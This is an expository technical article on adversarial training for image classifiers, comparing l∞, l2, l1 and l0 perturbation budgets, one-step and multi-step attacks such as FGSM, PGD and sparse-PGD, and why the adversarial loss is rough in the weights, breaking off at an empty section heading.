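# Roughness of adversarial loss landscapes under different perturbation norms, and the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks

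## Adversarial training, perturbation norms and the cost of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In image classification, the setting for most of the research, the altered picture often looks the same to a person. Adversarial training is among the most reliable defences. At every step of training, an algorithm (the attack) searches for small changes to the training images that raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. The search takes up most of the computation. A quick search computes one gradient per image and a thorough one computes ten or twenty, and researchers have tried for years to get the robustness of a thorough search from a quick one.

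How well that works depends on what counts as a small change. Most work limits how much any value in the image can change. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) instead limit the number of pixels that change. They report that fast adversarial training collapses under this limit because one-step attacks choose poor pixels to change, and that remedies developed for other limits do not fully fix the collapse. They also argue that this limit makes the training loss unusually rough, or "craggy".

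### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation over the network's weights of a maximum over changes to its inputs. For weights $\theta$ and $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

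Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$. The two conditions under the maximum define the perturbation budget by requiring that the change have size at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm and that the altered pixel values stay in their valid range. An attack tries to solve the inner maximization, and training performs the outer minimization by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The adversarial loss is the inner maximum as a function of the weights.

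If the exact maximum loss is small, no change within the budget can fool the network, which is why Mądry and colleagues describe the formula as a guarantee. But computing the exact maximum is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so practical training uses whatever change the attack finds. The loss at that change is at most the true maximum and may be well below it, so training minimises an underestimate.

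### The four budgets

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 input values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual budgets are these:

| Budget | What it limits | ε in training | ε in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Largest change to any value | 8/255 | 8/255 |
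| l2 | Euclidean length of the whole change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 24 | 12 |
| l0 | Number of pixels changed | 120 | 20 |

The budget sizes are conventions and do not describe equally strong attackers. Under the l∞ budget, each of the 3,072 values can move by about 3% of its range. Moving them all by that amount gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An attacker with the l1 testing budget of 12 could move every value by about 1/255, too little to notice, or move a dozen values from one end of their range to the other. The l0 budget does not limit the size of each change, so twenty pixels, about 2% of the image, can each take any valid colour. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, compare such changes to broken pixels in a screen or stickers on a road sign.

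The l0 budget also differs from the others in shape. The l∞, l2 and l1 budgets are convex: the average of two allowed changes is itself allowed. Take two l0 changes that alter two separate sets of 20 pixels, and their average alters 40, which breaks the limit. (Strictly, l0 is not even a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count of changed pixels as it was.)

For l1 and l0, researchers train with a larger budget than they test with. The factor of six for l0 comes from an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who trained networks with sTRADES and tested them all at 20 pixels. sTRADES uses a 20-step l0 attack and a loss that combines performance on clean images with stability under attack. The share of images still classified correctly rose from 34.0% when training also used 20 pixels to 61.7% at 120, then fell to 55.5% at 200. A training budget of 120 pixels was therefore the best of six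 settings for one multi-step method on one dataset, and the experiment does not show that it suits one-step training.

Papers on l0 attacks switch between counting pixels and counting input values, which can make the same budget look three times as large. For example, a change to 120 colour pixels can alter 360 input values. Zhong and colleagues count a pixel as changed if any of its three values changes. Dividing the number of values by three gives the number of pixels only when the attacker's budget is limited to whole pixels. An attacker free to choose any 360 values could change 360 different pixels, which is a larger budget than 120 pixels.

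### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the standard one-step attack for the l∞ budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss responds to each input value, and then moves every value by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

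This formula would be exact if the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget. The loss would then be a linear function of the change to the input, so each input value would contribute separately and the best change to each would be the full budget up or down. Real networks are only approximately linear over such distances. FGSM extrapolates from the gradient at one point and does not compute a second gradient to check the extrapolation.

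Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In its general form, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot s(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $s$ turns the gradient into the steepest direction for the norm in use, and $\Pi_S$ moves the result back to the nearest point of the budget if the step has left it. (The name says "descent", although the attack climbs the loss.) Under l∞, $s$ is the sign function and the projection just clips each value to the interval from −ε to ε. Under l2, $s$ rescales the gradient to a fixed length. In their CIFAR-10 experiments Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2/255 each, starting from a random point within the budget, and tested with 20.

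Attacks under an l0 budget are more complicated because they have to find which pixels to change as well as how much to change them. Sparse-PGD (sPGD), introduced by Zhong and colleagues, keeps a set of magnitudes and a separate score for each pixel. At each iteration, it updates both by gradient steps and applies the magnitudes only at the pixels with the highest scores. Training with sPGD normally uses 20 iterations.

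### Where the cost comes from

A forward pass runs images through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients of that loss. Standard training needs one forward and one backward pass for each weight update. Every attack step needs another pair, so training with a $K$-step attack takes $K+1$ pairs per update, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. FGSM training thus takes 2 pairs, training with 7-step PGD takes 8, and training with 20-step sPGD takes 21. Some papers don't count the final pair and describe $K$-step training as $K$ times slower than standard training. The finished network needs only one forward pass to classify an image, however it was trained.

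Measured times closely follow the number of forward-backward pairs per update. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set at 25.4 seconds with FGSM and 104.9 seconds with 7-step PGD, a ratio of 4.1, compared with 4 for the number of pairs. "Free" adversarial training, from *Adversarial Training for Free!* by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), needs only one pair per update because it computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass. In the same tests it took 13.1 seconds, about half the FGSM time and an eighth of the PGD time.

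The time needed to train a robust network also depends on the number of passes through the data. To reach 45% accuracy under attack, Wong and colleagues needed 15 passes with FGSM, 10 with PGD and 80 with the free method. Training took 6.3 minutes with FGSM and about 17.5 with each of the others, so one-step training was 2.8 times as fast. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, fixed the number of passes at 100 and measured 1,996 seconds for plain FGSM training and 6,954 for PGD training, a factor of 3.5. The potential speedup is larger under l0, where replacing 20 attack steps with one reduces the count from 21 pairs to 2.

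### Two landscapes

The term "loss landscape" can refer to two surfaces. The input landscape is the loss as a function of the image, with the weights fixed, and the attack climbs it. The weight landscape is the adversarial loss as a function of the weights, and training descends it. A landscape is rough when the loss or its gradient changes abruptly over a short distance. If the input landscape is rough, a single gradient is a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Roughness in the weight landscape makes the gradient a poor guide for updating the weights, even if the attack is perfect.

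Authors often conflate the loss landscape over inputs with the one over weights, or write "loss surface" and leave readers to work out which they mean from the axes of a plot. When Shafahi and colleagues report that adversarial training smooths the loss surface, their plots show how the loss changes as the input image varies. That result does not carry over to the weights. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) describes a loss that becomes flatter around the data but sharper around the weights. It measures sharpness by the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, after normalising the weights, and its proof covers only a simple linear classifier.

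The evidence for deep networks is experimental. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tracks the weight landscape during training and finds that it sharpens as robustness on training images increasingly exceeds robustness on test images. This is a correlation, but it also appears across training methods. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots the weight landscape of networks trained with one-step attacks and finds drastic jumps, which it links to collapse. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that few earlier studies had examined adversarial training in weight space.

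### Two gaps

Comparisons of one-step and multi-step attacks also involve two quantities that are easy to confuse. The attack gap is the extra loss that a multi-step attack finds on a given network:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{multi}}, y) - L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{one}}, y).$$

The training gap is the difference in robust accuracy between a network trained with a multi-step attack and one trained with a one-step attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both networks must be tested with the same attack.

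A small gap between one-step and multi-step attacks does not ensure a small gap in robustness between the networks trained with them. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, the loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM for the first part of training. Yet when they stopped FGSM training early enough to keep its robustness, the networks averaged 36.4% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for networks trained with 10-step PGD. Part of that 14-point difference probably comes from the shorter training rather than the weaker attack, but the two effects are hard to separate in this comparison.

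The gap between one-step and multi-step training also depends on which version of multi-step training is used as the baseline. In Pan and Yao's results, plain FGSM training reaches 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. PGD training reaches 44.3%, a gap of 7 points, and a version that averages the weights over the course of training reaches 50.5%, a gap of about 13 points.

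### Collapse, and why the test must be stronger than the training

Wong and colleagues gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden failure of one-step training, in which robust accuracy under PGD drops to zero while the network goes on resisting the one-step attack. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, it happened around the 23rd pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone watching only the training attack would have concluded that the network had just become twice as robust. Accuracy on clean images gives no warning either: one collapsed network in the experiments of Wong and colleagues classified 85.2% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. (Robust overfitting is a different problem, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images as training continues.)

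Robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Even without a collapse, the bound can be loose. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against the 7-step attack it had trained on, and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Exact figures are available only for small networks. Wong and colleagues computed them for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for multi-step training at a budget of 0.1. At a budget of 0.3, the computation was too large to finish.

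Under l0 budgets, the bound can be very loose. Zhong and colleagues tested a network trained with PGD0, an older multi-step l0 attack, and measured 61.1% robust accuracy against PGD0. Against sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), their suite of gradient attacks and random search, the same network's robust accuracy was 4.5%. More gradient steps do not always expose such a weakness. A network trained with sAT, which is ordinary adversarial training against sPGD, kept about 75% accuracy against sPGD even when the attack ran for up to 10,000 iterations, but random search, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 36.2%.

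## What one gradient step can find under each norm

A one-step attack treats the loss as linear and takes the step that would increase it most if it were. Both that step and the chance that the linear approximation is badly wrong vary greatly between norms.

### The best move on a linear loss

Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient with respect to the image. The linear forecast is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

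so the attacker wants the largest possible sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ within the budget. Ignore for now the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

Under l∞, each value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best step is the FGSM step $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$. Under l2, the sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$, so the best step is the rescaled gradient $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$. Under l1, the sizes of all the changes can add up to at most ε, and each unit of change to value $i$ can raise the sum by $|g_i|$. The best step therefore puts the whole change into the value with the largest $|g_i|$. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists these three solutions. If several values tie for the largest $|g_i|$ under l1, any split of the change among them is equally good, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent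 Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

One formula covers all three cases. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) derives a one-step attack for a general lp norm with a Lagrange multiplier, and the result amounts to

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

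For p = ∞ the exponent $q-1$ is 0, so the step depends only on the signs of the gradient's components. For p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step is proportional to the gradient. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the step concentrates on the coordinate with the steepest slope. The predicted gain is $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$ for every p in this range. The formula doesn't cover p below 1, so l0 needs a separate argument.

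Pixel limits change the l1 answer more than the others. No value can move by more than 1, so a budget of 24 has to be spread over at least 24 values. The best linear move then works down the list from the steepest slope, pushing each value to the end of its range until the budget runs out. (Practical l1 attacks also move several values at a time, as Zhong and colleagues note.)

An l0 budget limits only how many values can change, so the best linear step moves each chosen value all the way to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its gradient $g_i$. If $r_i$ is the distance from value $i$ to that bound, changing it adds $|g_i|r_i$ to the linear estimate of the loss. When the budget counts pixels, the attacker sums this quantity over each pixel's red, green and blue values and changes the $k$ pixels with the highest totals.

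The l1 and l0 rules can rank the same values differently. Suppose one value has a slope of 3 but can change by only 0.1, and another has a slope of 1 and can change by 0.9. The l1 rule starts with the first, because it raises the predicted loss more per unit of change. If only one value may change, the l0 rule picks the second, because changing it fully raises the predicted loss by 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the first.

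If the loss were linear, this top-$k$ move would maximize it exactly under l0. The odd shape of the l0 budget can therefore defeat a one-step attack only when the loss is curved.

### What the forecast leaves out

The next term in the Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input values. If the curvature in every direction stays below $\lambda$ in size all the way from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the linear forecast is wrong by at most $\tfrac12\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$. Going twice as far in the same direction doubles the forecast gain and quadruples the bound on the error. A linear forecast is therefore safest over short moves, and the usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow moves of very different lengths:

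| Budget | Greatest Euclidean length of a change | Length squared |
|---|---|---|
| l2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 3.0 |
| l1, ε = 24 | 4.9 | 24 |
| l0, 20 pixels | 7.7 | 60 |
| l0, 120 pixels | 19.0 | 360 |

The l1 figure is the square root of 24 because 24 values each move by 1. The l0 figures are the square roots of 60 and 360 because they cover 20 and 120 pixels, with three values per pixel. For the same $\lambda$, the error bound at the l0 training budget of 120 pixels is about 120 times the l∞ bound and 1,440 times the l2 bound.

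These lengths are upper limits, and reaching the l1 and l0 limits depends on the pixels' starting values. A black pixel can change all the way to white, but each value in a mid-grey pixel can change by only 0.5 in either direction. If all 120 pixels were mid-grey, the greatest length would be 9.5 instead of 19. That is still more than five times the l∞ length.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step under l∞ and the rescaled gradient step under l2 each come within an error of order ε² of the true maximum. The gain is of order ε, so the error becomes negligible by comparison as the budget shrinks. One-step attacks are therefore nearly optimal at small enough budgets, though the result does not quantify the error at 8/255.

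Shrinking the l0 budget does not make moves arbitrarily small in the same way. The smallest budget that allows any change is one pixel, and taking a pixel from black to white moves the image by √3 ≈ 1.73 in l2 distance, almost exactly as far as an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows across the whole image. Changing fewer pixels shortens the total move, but each changed pixel still moves as far as before, so the gradient's prediction for any individual pixel gets no more reliable.

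The forecast error depends on curvature as well as length. A sparse change is affected only by the curvature among the values it alters, while an l∞ change can be affected by the curvature among all 3,072. As an extreme case, suppose every entry of $H$ were the same number $c$. The neglected term would then be $\tfrac12 c$ times the square of the summed changes. If all the changes had the same sign, that sum could reach about 96 under l∞ but only 60 with 20 pixels, so the l∞ forecast would be worse. With 120 pixels the sum could reach 360, and the l0 forecast would be worse again. Real networks also don't curve evenly. Many use units whose response is piecewise linear, so the gradient stays fixed for a stretch and then jumps, and a longer move tends to cross more of these jumps. The lengths in the table are a good reason to distrust one-step l0 attacks, but the size of the error depends on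 the network.

### An example with two inputs

A small made-up loss shows how the error can change the choice of place. Let

$$L(a,b) = 2a - 1.9a^2 + b,$$

starting from $a = b = 0$. The slopes there are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The loss is straight in $b$ but bends down in $a$, peaking at $a \approx 0.53$.

With an l∞ budget of 0.1, one step raises both inputs to 0.1. The linear forecast is 0.3, slightly above the actual loss of 0.281. This is the true maximum within the budget, since the loss is still rising in both inputs at that point. With an l2 budget of 0.1, one step is nearly optimal. The rescaled gradient reaches a loss of 0.2084, compared with 0.2090 for the best possible change.

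If the attacker can change only one input, but to any value between 0 and 1, the linear forecast is a gain of 2 for pushing $a$ to 1 and 1 for pushing $b$ to 1. A one-step attack therefore changes $a$ and gains 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, while changing $b$ would have gained 1.0. The move in $a$ is ten times as long as under l∞ and the forecast error is a hundred times as large (1.9 instead of 0.019), enough to reverse the ranking of the two inputs.

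Reducing the size of the move doesn't fix this. Changing $a$ alone can raise the loss to only about 0.53, a little over half of what the attacker can reach by changing $b$. The attacker's error is choosing the wrong value to change. An l∞ attack moves every value, so a one-step attack can get only the directions and sizes of the moves wrong. Zhong and colleagues find the location error in real one-step l0 training, where the pixels the attack selects hardly overlap with those that a much stronger attack selects.

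An l1 constraint can produce the same mistake. Suppose the two changes can add up to at most 1, again with each input between 0 and 1. One step puts the whole change into $a$ and gives 0.1, while the best change, about 0.26 in $a$ and 0.74 in $b$, gives 1.13. l1 and l0 differ in how easily further gradient steps can undo the error.

### Why the l0 budget is hard to search

At the bad l1 point, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the slope of the loss is −1.8 in $a$ and 1 in $b$. The attack can repeatedly decrease $a$ and increase $b$ by the same small amount, and each step raises the loss until it reaches the maximum of 1.13. Every point along the way is within the l1 budget because the budget is convex.

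The l0 budget in this example consists of two line segments, one along each axis, which meet only at the origin. To get from $a$ to $b$ without leaving the budget, an attack has to go back through the origin, where the loss is 0. The shape of the budget therefore makes the point $a \approx 0.53$ a local maximum within it, even though the loss function itself is concave and so has no bad local maxima.

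For a real image of 1,024 pixels, the allowed set has about 5 × 10⁴¹ pieces, one for each choice of 20 pixels to change. Each piece is a 60-dimensional box that is convex and quite easy to search with gradients, but the union of the boxes is not convex, and the best box is hard to find. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) describes maximising the loss over this set as "non-convex and highly non-smooth", and lists it as one of two main obstacles to proving how well adversarially trained classifiers perform on new data.

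Under l0, the projection in PGD keeps the $k$ largest changes and sets the rest to zero. PGD0, the older multi-step l0 attack, works this way, and the two-input example shows how it gets stuck. At $a \approx 0.53$, the slope in $a$ is zero and the slope in $b$ is 1. A step of size 0.1 raises $b$ to 0.1, but the projection resets it to zero because $a$ is larger. Every later step does the same, so $b$ never grows large enough to replace $a$.

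With a step larger than 0.53, $b$ overtakes $a$, and the projection removes all of $a$ instead. Near the tie, a tiny difference determines which coordinate is kept. The projection sends (0.501, 0.500) to (0.501, 0) and (0.500, 0.501) to (0, 0.501), so two points about 0.001 apart end up about 0.7 apart. Projection onto a convex set, by contrast, never increases the distance between two points. Under l0, the chosen positions stay the same through many small changes and then switch abruptly.

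### Sparse-PGD, step by step

Sparse-PGD avoids the erasure by storing the choice of pixels separately from the size of the changes. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the change as a product,

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The magnitude tensor $p$ holds a proposed change for each of the 3,072 input values, including those at pixels the attack is not currently altering. The mask $m$ has a single entry for each pixel, which is 1 if the attack alters the pixel and 0 if it does not, with at most $k$ ones. Behind the mask lies a set of continuous scores $\tilde m$, again one per pixel. The algorithm runs as follows.

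1. Fill $p$ and $\tilde m$ with random numbers, and set $m$ to 1 at the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.
2. Run the network on $x + p \odot m$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values of the change.
3. Move the magnitudes as in an l∞ attack, $p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\operatorname{sign}(g_p)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and the projection $\Pi$ only keeps $x+p$ between 0 and 1. The gradient $g_p$ comes in two variants, described below.
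4. Move the scores by a step of fixed length $\beta$, $\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\, g_{\tilde m}/\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2$. The attack skips this step when the gradient of the scores is practically zero.
5. Set the mask to 1 at the $k$ highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
6. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new random scores. Otherwise return to step 2.

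Step 4 needs a gradient that strictly speaking does not exist. Small changes in the scores leave the mask as it is, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere, and where two scores cross it is undefined. Zhong and Liu leave the top-$k$ selection out of the derivative and keep only the sigmoid $\sigma$, an S-shaped function that squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1:

$$g_{\tilde m} = g \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m),$$

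added up over the three colours of each pixel. The factor $g \odot p$ has a simple meaning. For a pixel that the mask leaves out, it is the linear forecast of how much the loss would rise if the attack applied the stored change. So sPGD still relies on linear forecasts over long moves to choose its pixels. Its advantage is that it repeats the forecast from many different points and accumulates the results in the scores.

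The two variants of $g_p$ differ in which magnitudes they update. The projected gradient, $g \odot m$, is zero outside the mask, so with 20 pixels at most 60 of the 3,072 magnitudes change in an iteration. The unprojected gradient, $g \odot \sigma(\tilde m)$, replaces the mask with the sigmoid of the scores. The sigmoid is always positive and step 3 keeps only the sign, so the weighting does not affect the direction in which each magnitude moves. The unprojected variant therefore also improves the stored magnitudes at pixels the attack may select later. Zhong and Liu describe it as better at exploration and the projected variant as better at exploitation.

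The two-input example can serve as a test. Let one input change, use the unprojected variant with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and start with both magnitudes at 0.5 and a slightly higher score for $a$:

| Iteration | Magnitudes (a, b) | Scores (a, b) | Input changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.00 | a | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.12, 0.20 | b | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.30, 0.29 | a | 0.10 |
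| 3 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.39 | b | 1.00 |

The attack starts almost at the peak of $a$, where PGD0 gets stuck. Because the slope in $a$ is only 0.1 at that point, the score of $b$ rises much faster and the mask switches to $b$. In the second iteration $a$ is back at zero, where its slope is 2 again, and the attack makes the same mistake as the one-step attack. The third iteration measures the slope at $a = 1$, which is −1.8, and returns to $b$ at full size. The projected variant takes four iterations to reach full size in $b$, because it increases $b$ only while the mask includes it. The loss does not rise steadily on either path, and stopping after two iterations would have been worse than after one.

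On real networks, sPGD finds many adversarial examples that PGD0 misses. Zhong and Liu attacked a range of CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels. A network trained under the l∞ budget kept 25.2% robust accuracy against PGD0, but 15.6% against the unprojected variant of sPGD and 9.0% against the projected one. The unprojected variant was stronger against the network trained with sTRADES, leaving 81.7% robust accuracy compared with 84.6% for the projected one. This reversal supports running both variants in a serious test, as sparse-AutoAttack does, with up to 10,000 iterations each.

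sPGD can still miss a lot, particularly when the budget counts single values instead of whole pixels. Zhong and colleagues gave the mask a separate entry for each colour and attacked a network with a budget of 60 values. Robust accuracy was 76.6% and 73.5% against the two variants, but 64.2% against σ-zero, another gradient attack. Random search brought it down to 58.5%, even though they restricted it to 20 whole pixels.

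For training, Zhong and Liu change the attack in three ways. They let it alter more pixels than in testing, and they pick one of the two gradient variants at random for each batch of images, which adds no computation. They also wait for ten unchanged iterations before drawing new scores, because a restart wastes much of a 20-iteration run.

With a single iteration, the attack cannot restart, and it updates the scores only once from their random starting values. The result is not even the top-$k$ move for a linear loss, because the attack measures its gradient at a randomly altered image and can change the scores by only a limited amount. In the two-input example, one iteration from the starting point in the table ends at a loss of 0.75. If the scores had started at 0 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$, one iteration would have switched from $b$ to $a$ and ended at a loss of 0.43.

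## Why the adversarial loss is not smooth in the weights, and what the norm adds

The loss that adversarial training minimizes can have sharp kinks as a function of the weights, even when the network and its ordinary loss have none. This happens because the worst perturbation depends on the weights and can switch suddenly as they change.

### A kink in one dimension

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the switch with a model that has a single weight $\theta$ and a single input, $x = 1$. The loss is

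$$g(x,\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{\theta x}\big),$$

which is smooth in both. The attacker can move $x$ by up to ε in either direction, with no pixel limits. Since the loss grows with $\theta x$, the attacker raises $x$ to $1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and lowers it to $1-\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative. The adversarial loss is therefore

$$g_\varepsilon(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

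At $\theta = 0$ the input has no effect, so the loss is log 2 wherever the attacker moves the input. The two branches meet there and the loss is continuous, but its slope jumps by exactly ε, from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ just left of zero to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ just right of it. With ε = 0.6 the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and with ε = 1.2 it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1.

With the larger budget, the slope also changes sign, which makes $\theta = 0$ the minimum, so the best robust model ignores its input. Similarly, Liu and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with several classes, once the budget is large enough, setting every weight to zero minimises the loss, and the classifier gives the same output for every image.

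Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate cannot settle at a minimum like this. With ε = 1.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight just to the right of zero moves left by about 0.11. The slope to the left of zero is about −0.1, so the weight moves back by 0.01 per step, crosses zero after ten or eleven steps, and then moves left by about 0.11 again. Near a smooth minimum, the steps would get smaller as the weight approached because the slope would shrink.

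### Ties between perturbations

The adversarial loss has a kink only where two perturbations tie for worst and have different weight gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights: the generalised gradients of the maximum are the gradients at the tied perturbations and all weighted averages of them. In the one-weight model, every perturbation ties at $\theta = 0$, and with ε = 1.2 the generalised gradients fill the interval from −0.1 to 1.1.

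Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify adversarial training, concluding that a step against the gradient at any one worst perturbation lowers the adversarial loss if that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* disproves this with a counterexample in which the step can raise the loss whatever the learning rate. The one-weight model with ε = 1.2 is another counterexample. At $\theta = 0$, raising the input to 2.2 is a worst perturbation with gradient 1.1, but a step to the left raises the loss because the loss is already at its minimum. Training will rarely land exactly on a point where perturbations tie for worst, but an ordinary step can easily cross one.

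These kinks always bend upwards, because the maximum of several smooth functions can have a V-shaped corner but never an upside-down one. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) describes the adversarial loss as weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough quadratic function of the weights makes it convex.

The adversarial loss is still continuous in the weights. Let $\delta_1$ be the worst perturbation at weights $\theta_1$, and suppose the adversarial loss is lower at $\theta_2$. The attacker could still use $\delta_1$ at $\theta_2$, so the adversarial loss there is at least $L(\theta_2, x+\delta_1)$. The adversarial loss therefore cannot fall by more than the ordinary loss falls on the fixed input $x+\delta_1$.

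This argument requires an exact attack. A one-step attack may miss the worst perturbation, and the loss it finds can then jump. Take the two-input loss from the previous section and replace the 2 with an adjustable weight $w$:

$$L(a,b) = wa - 1.9a^2 + b.$$

If the attacker can change only one input, a one-step attack changes $b$ when $w$ is below 1 and $a$ when $w$ is above 1. As $w$ rises past 1, the loss under this attack drops from 1 to −0.9, although the true maximum is 1 on both sides. Under an l∞ budget of 0.1, the attack raises both inputs on either side of $w = 1$, so the loss does not jump there. It jumps at $w = 0$, where the attack stops raising $a$, but only by 0.019. One-step training under l0 can therefore involve jumps in the loss itself as well as kinks.

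### Larger budgets under l∞

For general networks, Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss has a gradient that changes at a limited rate. One constant, $L_{\theta\theta}$, limits how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights move, and another, $L_{\theta x}$, limits how fast it changes as the input moves. They then prove

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

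The factor 2ε is the greatest distance between two perturbations within the budget. As $\theta_2$ approaches $\theta_1$, the first term on the right vanishes but $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ remains, so the bound still allows a jump. In the one-weight model, the gradient at $\theta = 0$ changes by half as much as the input, so the bound allows a jump of ε, which is the size of the actual jump.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) calls a function with such a leftover constant approximately smooth. The paper bounds how much worse a robust network does on new data than on its training data. The constant adds a term to this bound that grows with ε and the number of training steps, and the paper offers this term as an explanation of robust overfitting.

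Liu and colleagues tested the effect of budget size by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with l∞ budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In the first 2,000 weight updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the networks stayed closer to their starting weights. In the last 2,000 updates, the order reversed. The gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but stayed large at 8/255, so the weights were still moving back and forth. The largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature in the steepest directions, also rose with the budget, even after correction for differences in the overall scale of the loss.

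Another of their experiments links this curvature to changes in the perturbations. They moved the weights of a trained network the same distance both ways along a direction, attacked both versions, and compared the perturbations. When the direction was random, the perturbations were very similar and the robust error didn't change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the perturbations differed much more and the robust error rose sharply. This is expected if changes in the perturbations roughen the loss, although a sharp change in the network could also cause both.

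The effects on final accuracy under l∞ are modest. Liu and colleagues reduced the robust error of a ResNet-18 from 57.3% to 55.7% under a 100-step attack by starting training with a perturbation budget of zero and raising it gradually. Warming up the learning rate instead did not give similar benefits. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* reports a gain of similar size from EntropySGD, an optimiser that in effect averages the loss over nearby weights. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.3% for a larger network. Neither method changes only the smoothness of the loss, so these gains are a loose estimate of how much roughness lowers accuracy.

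### Where the kinks lie under each norm

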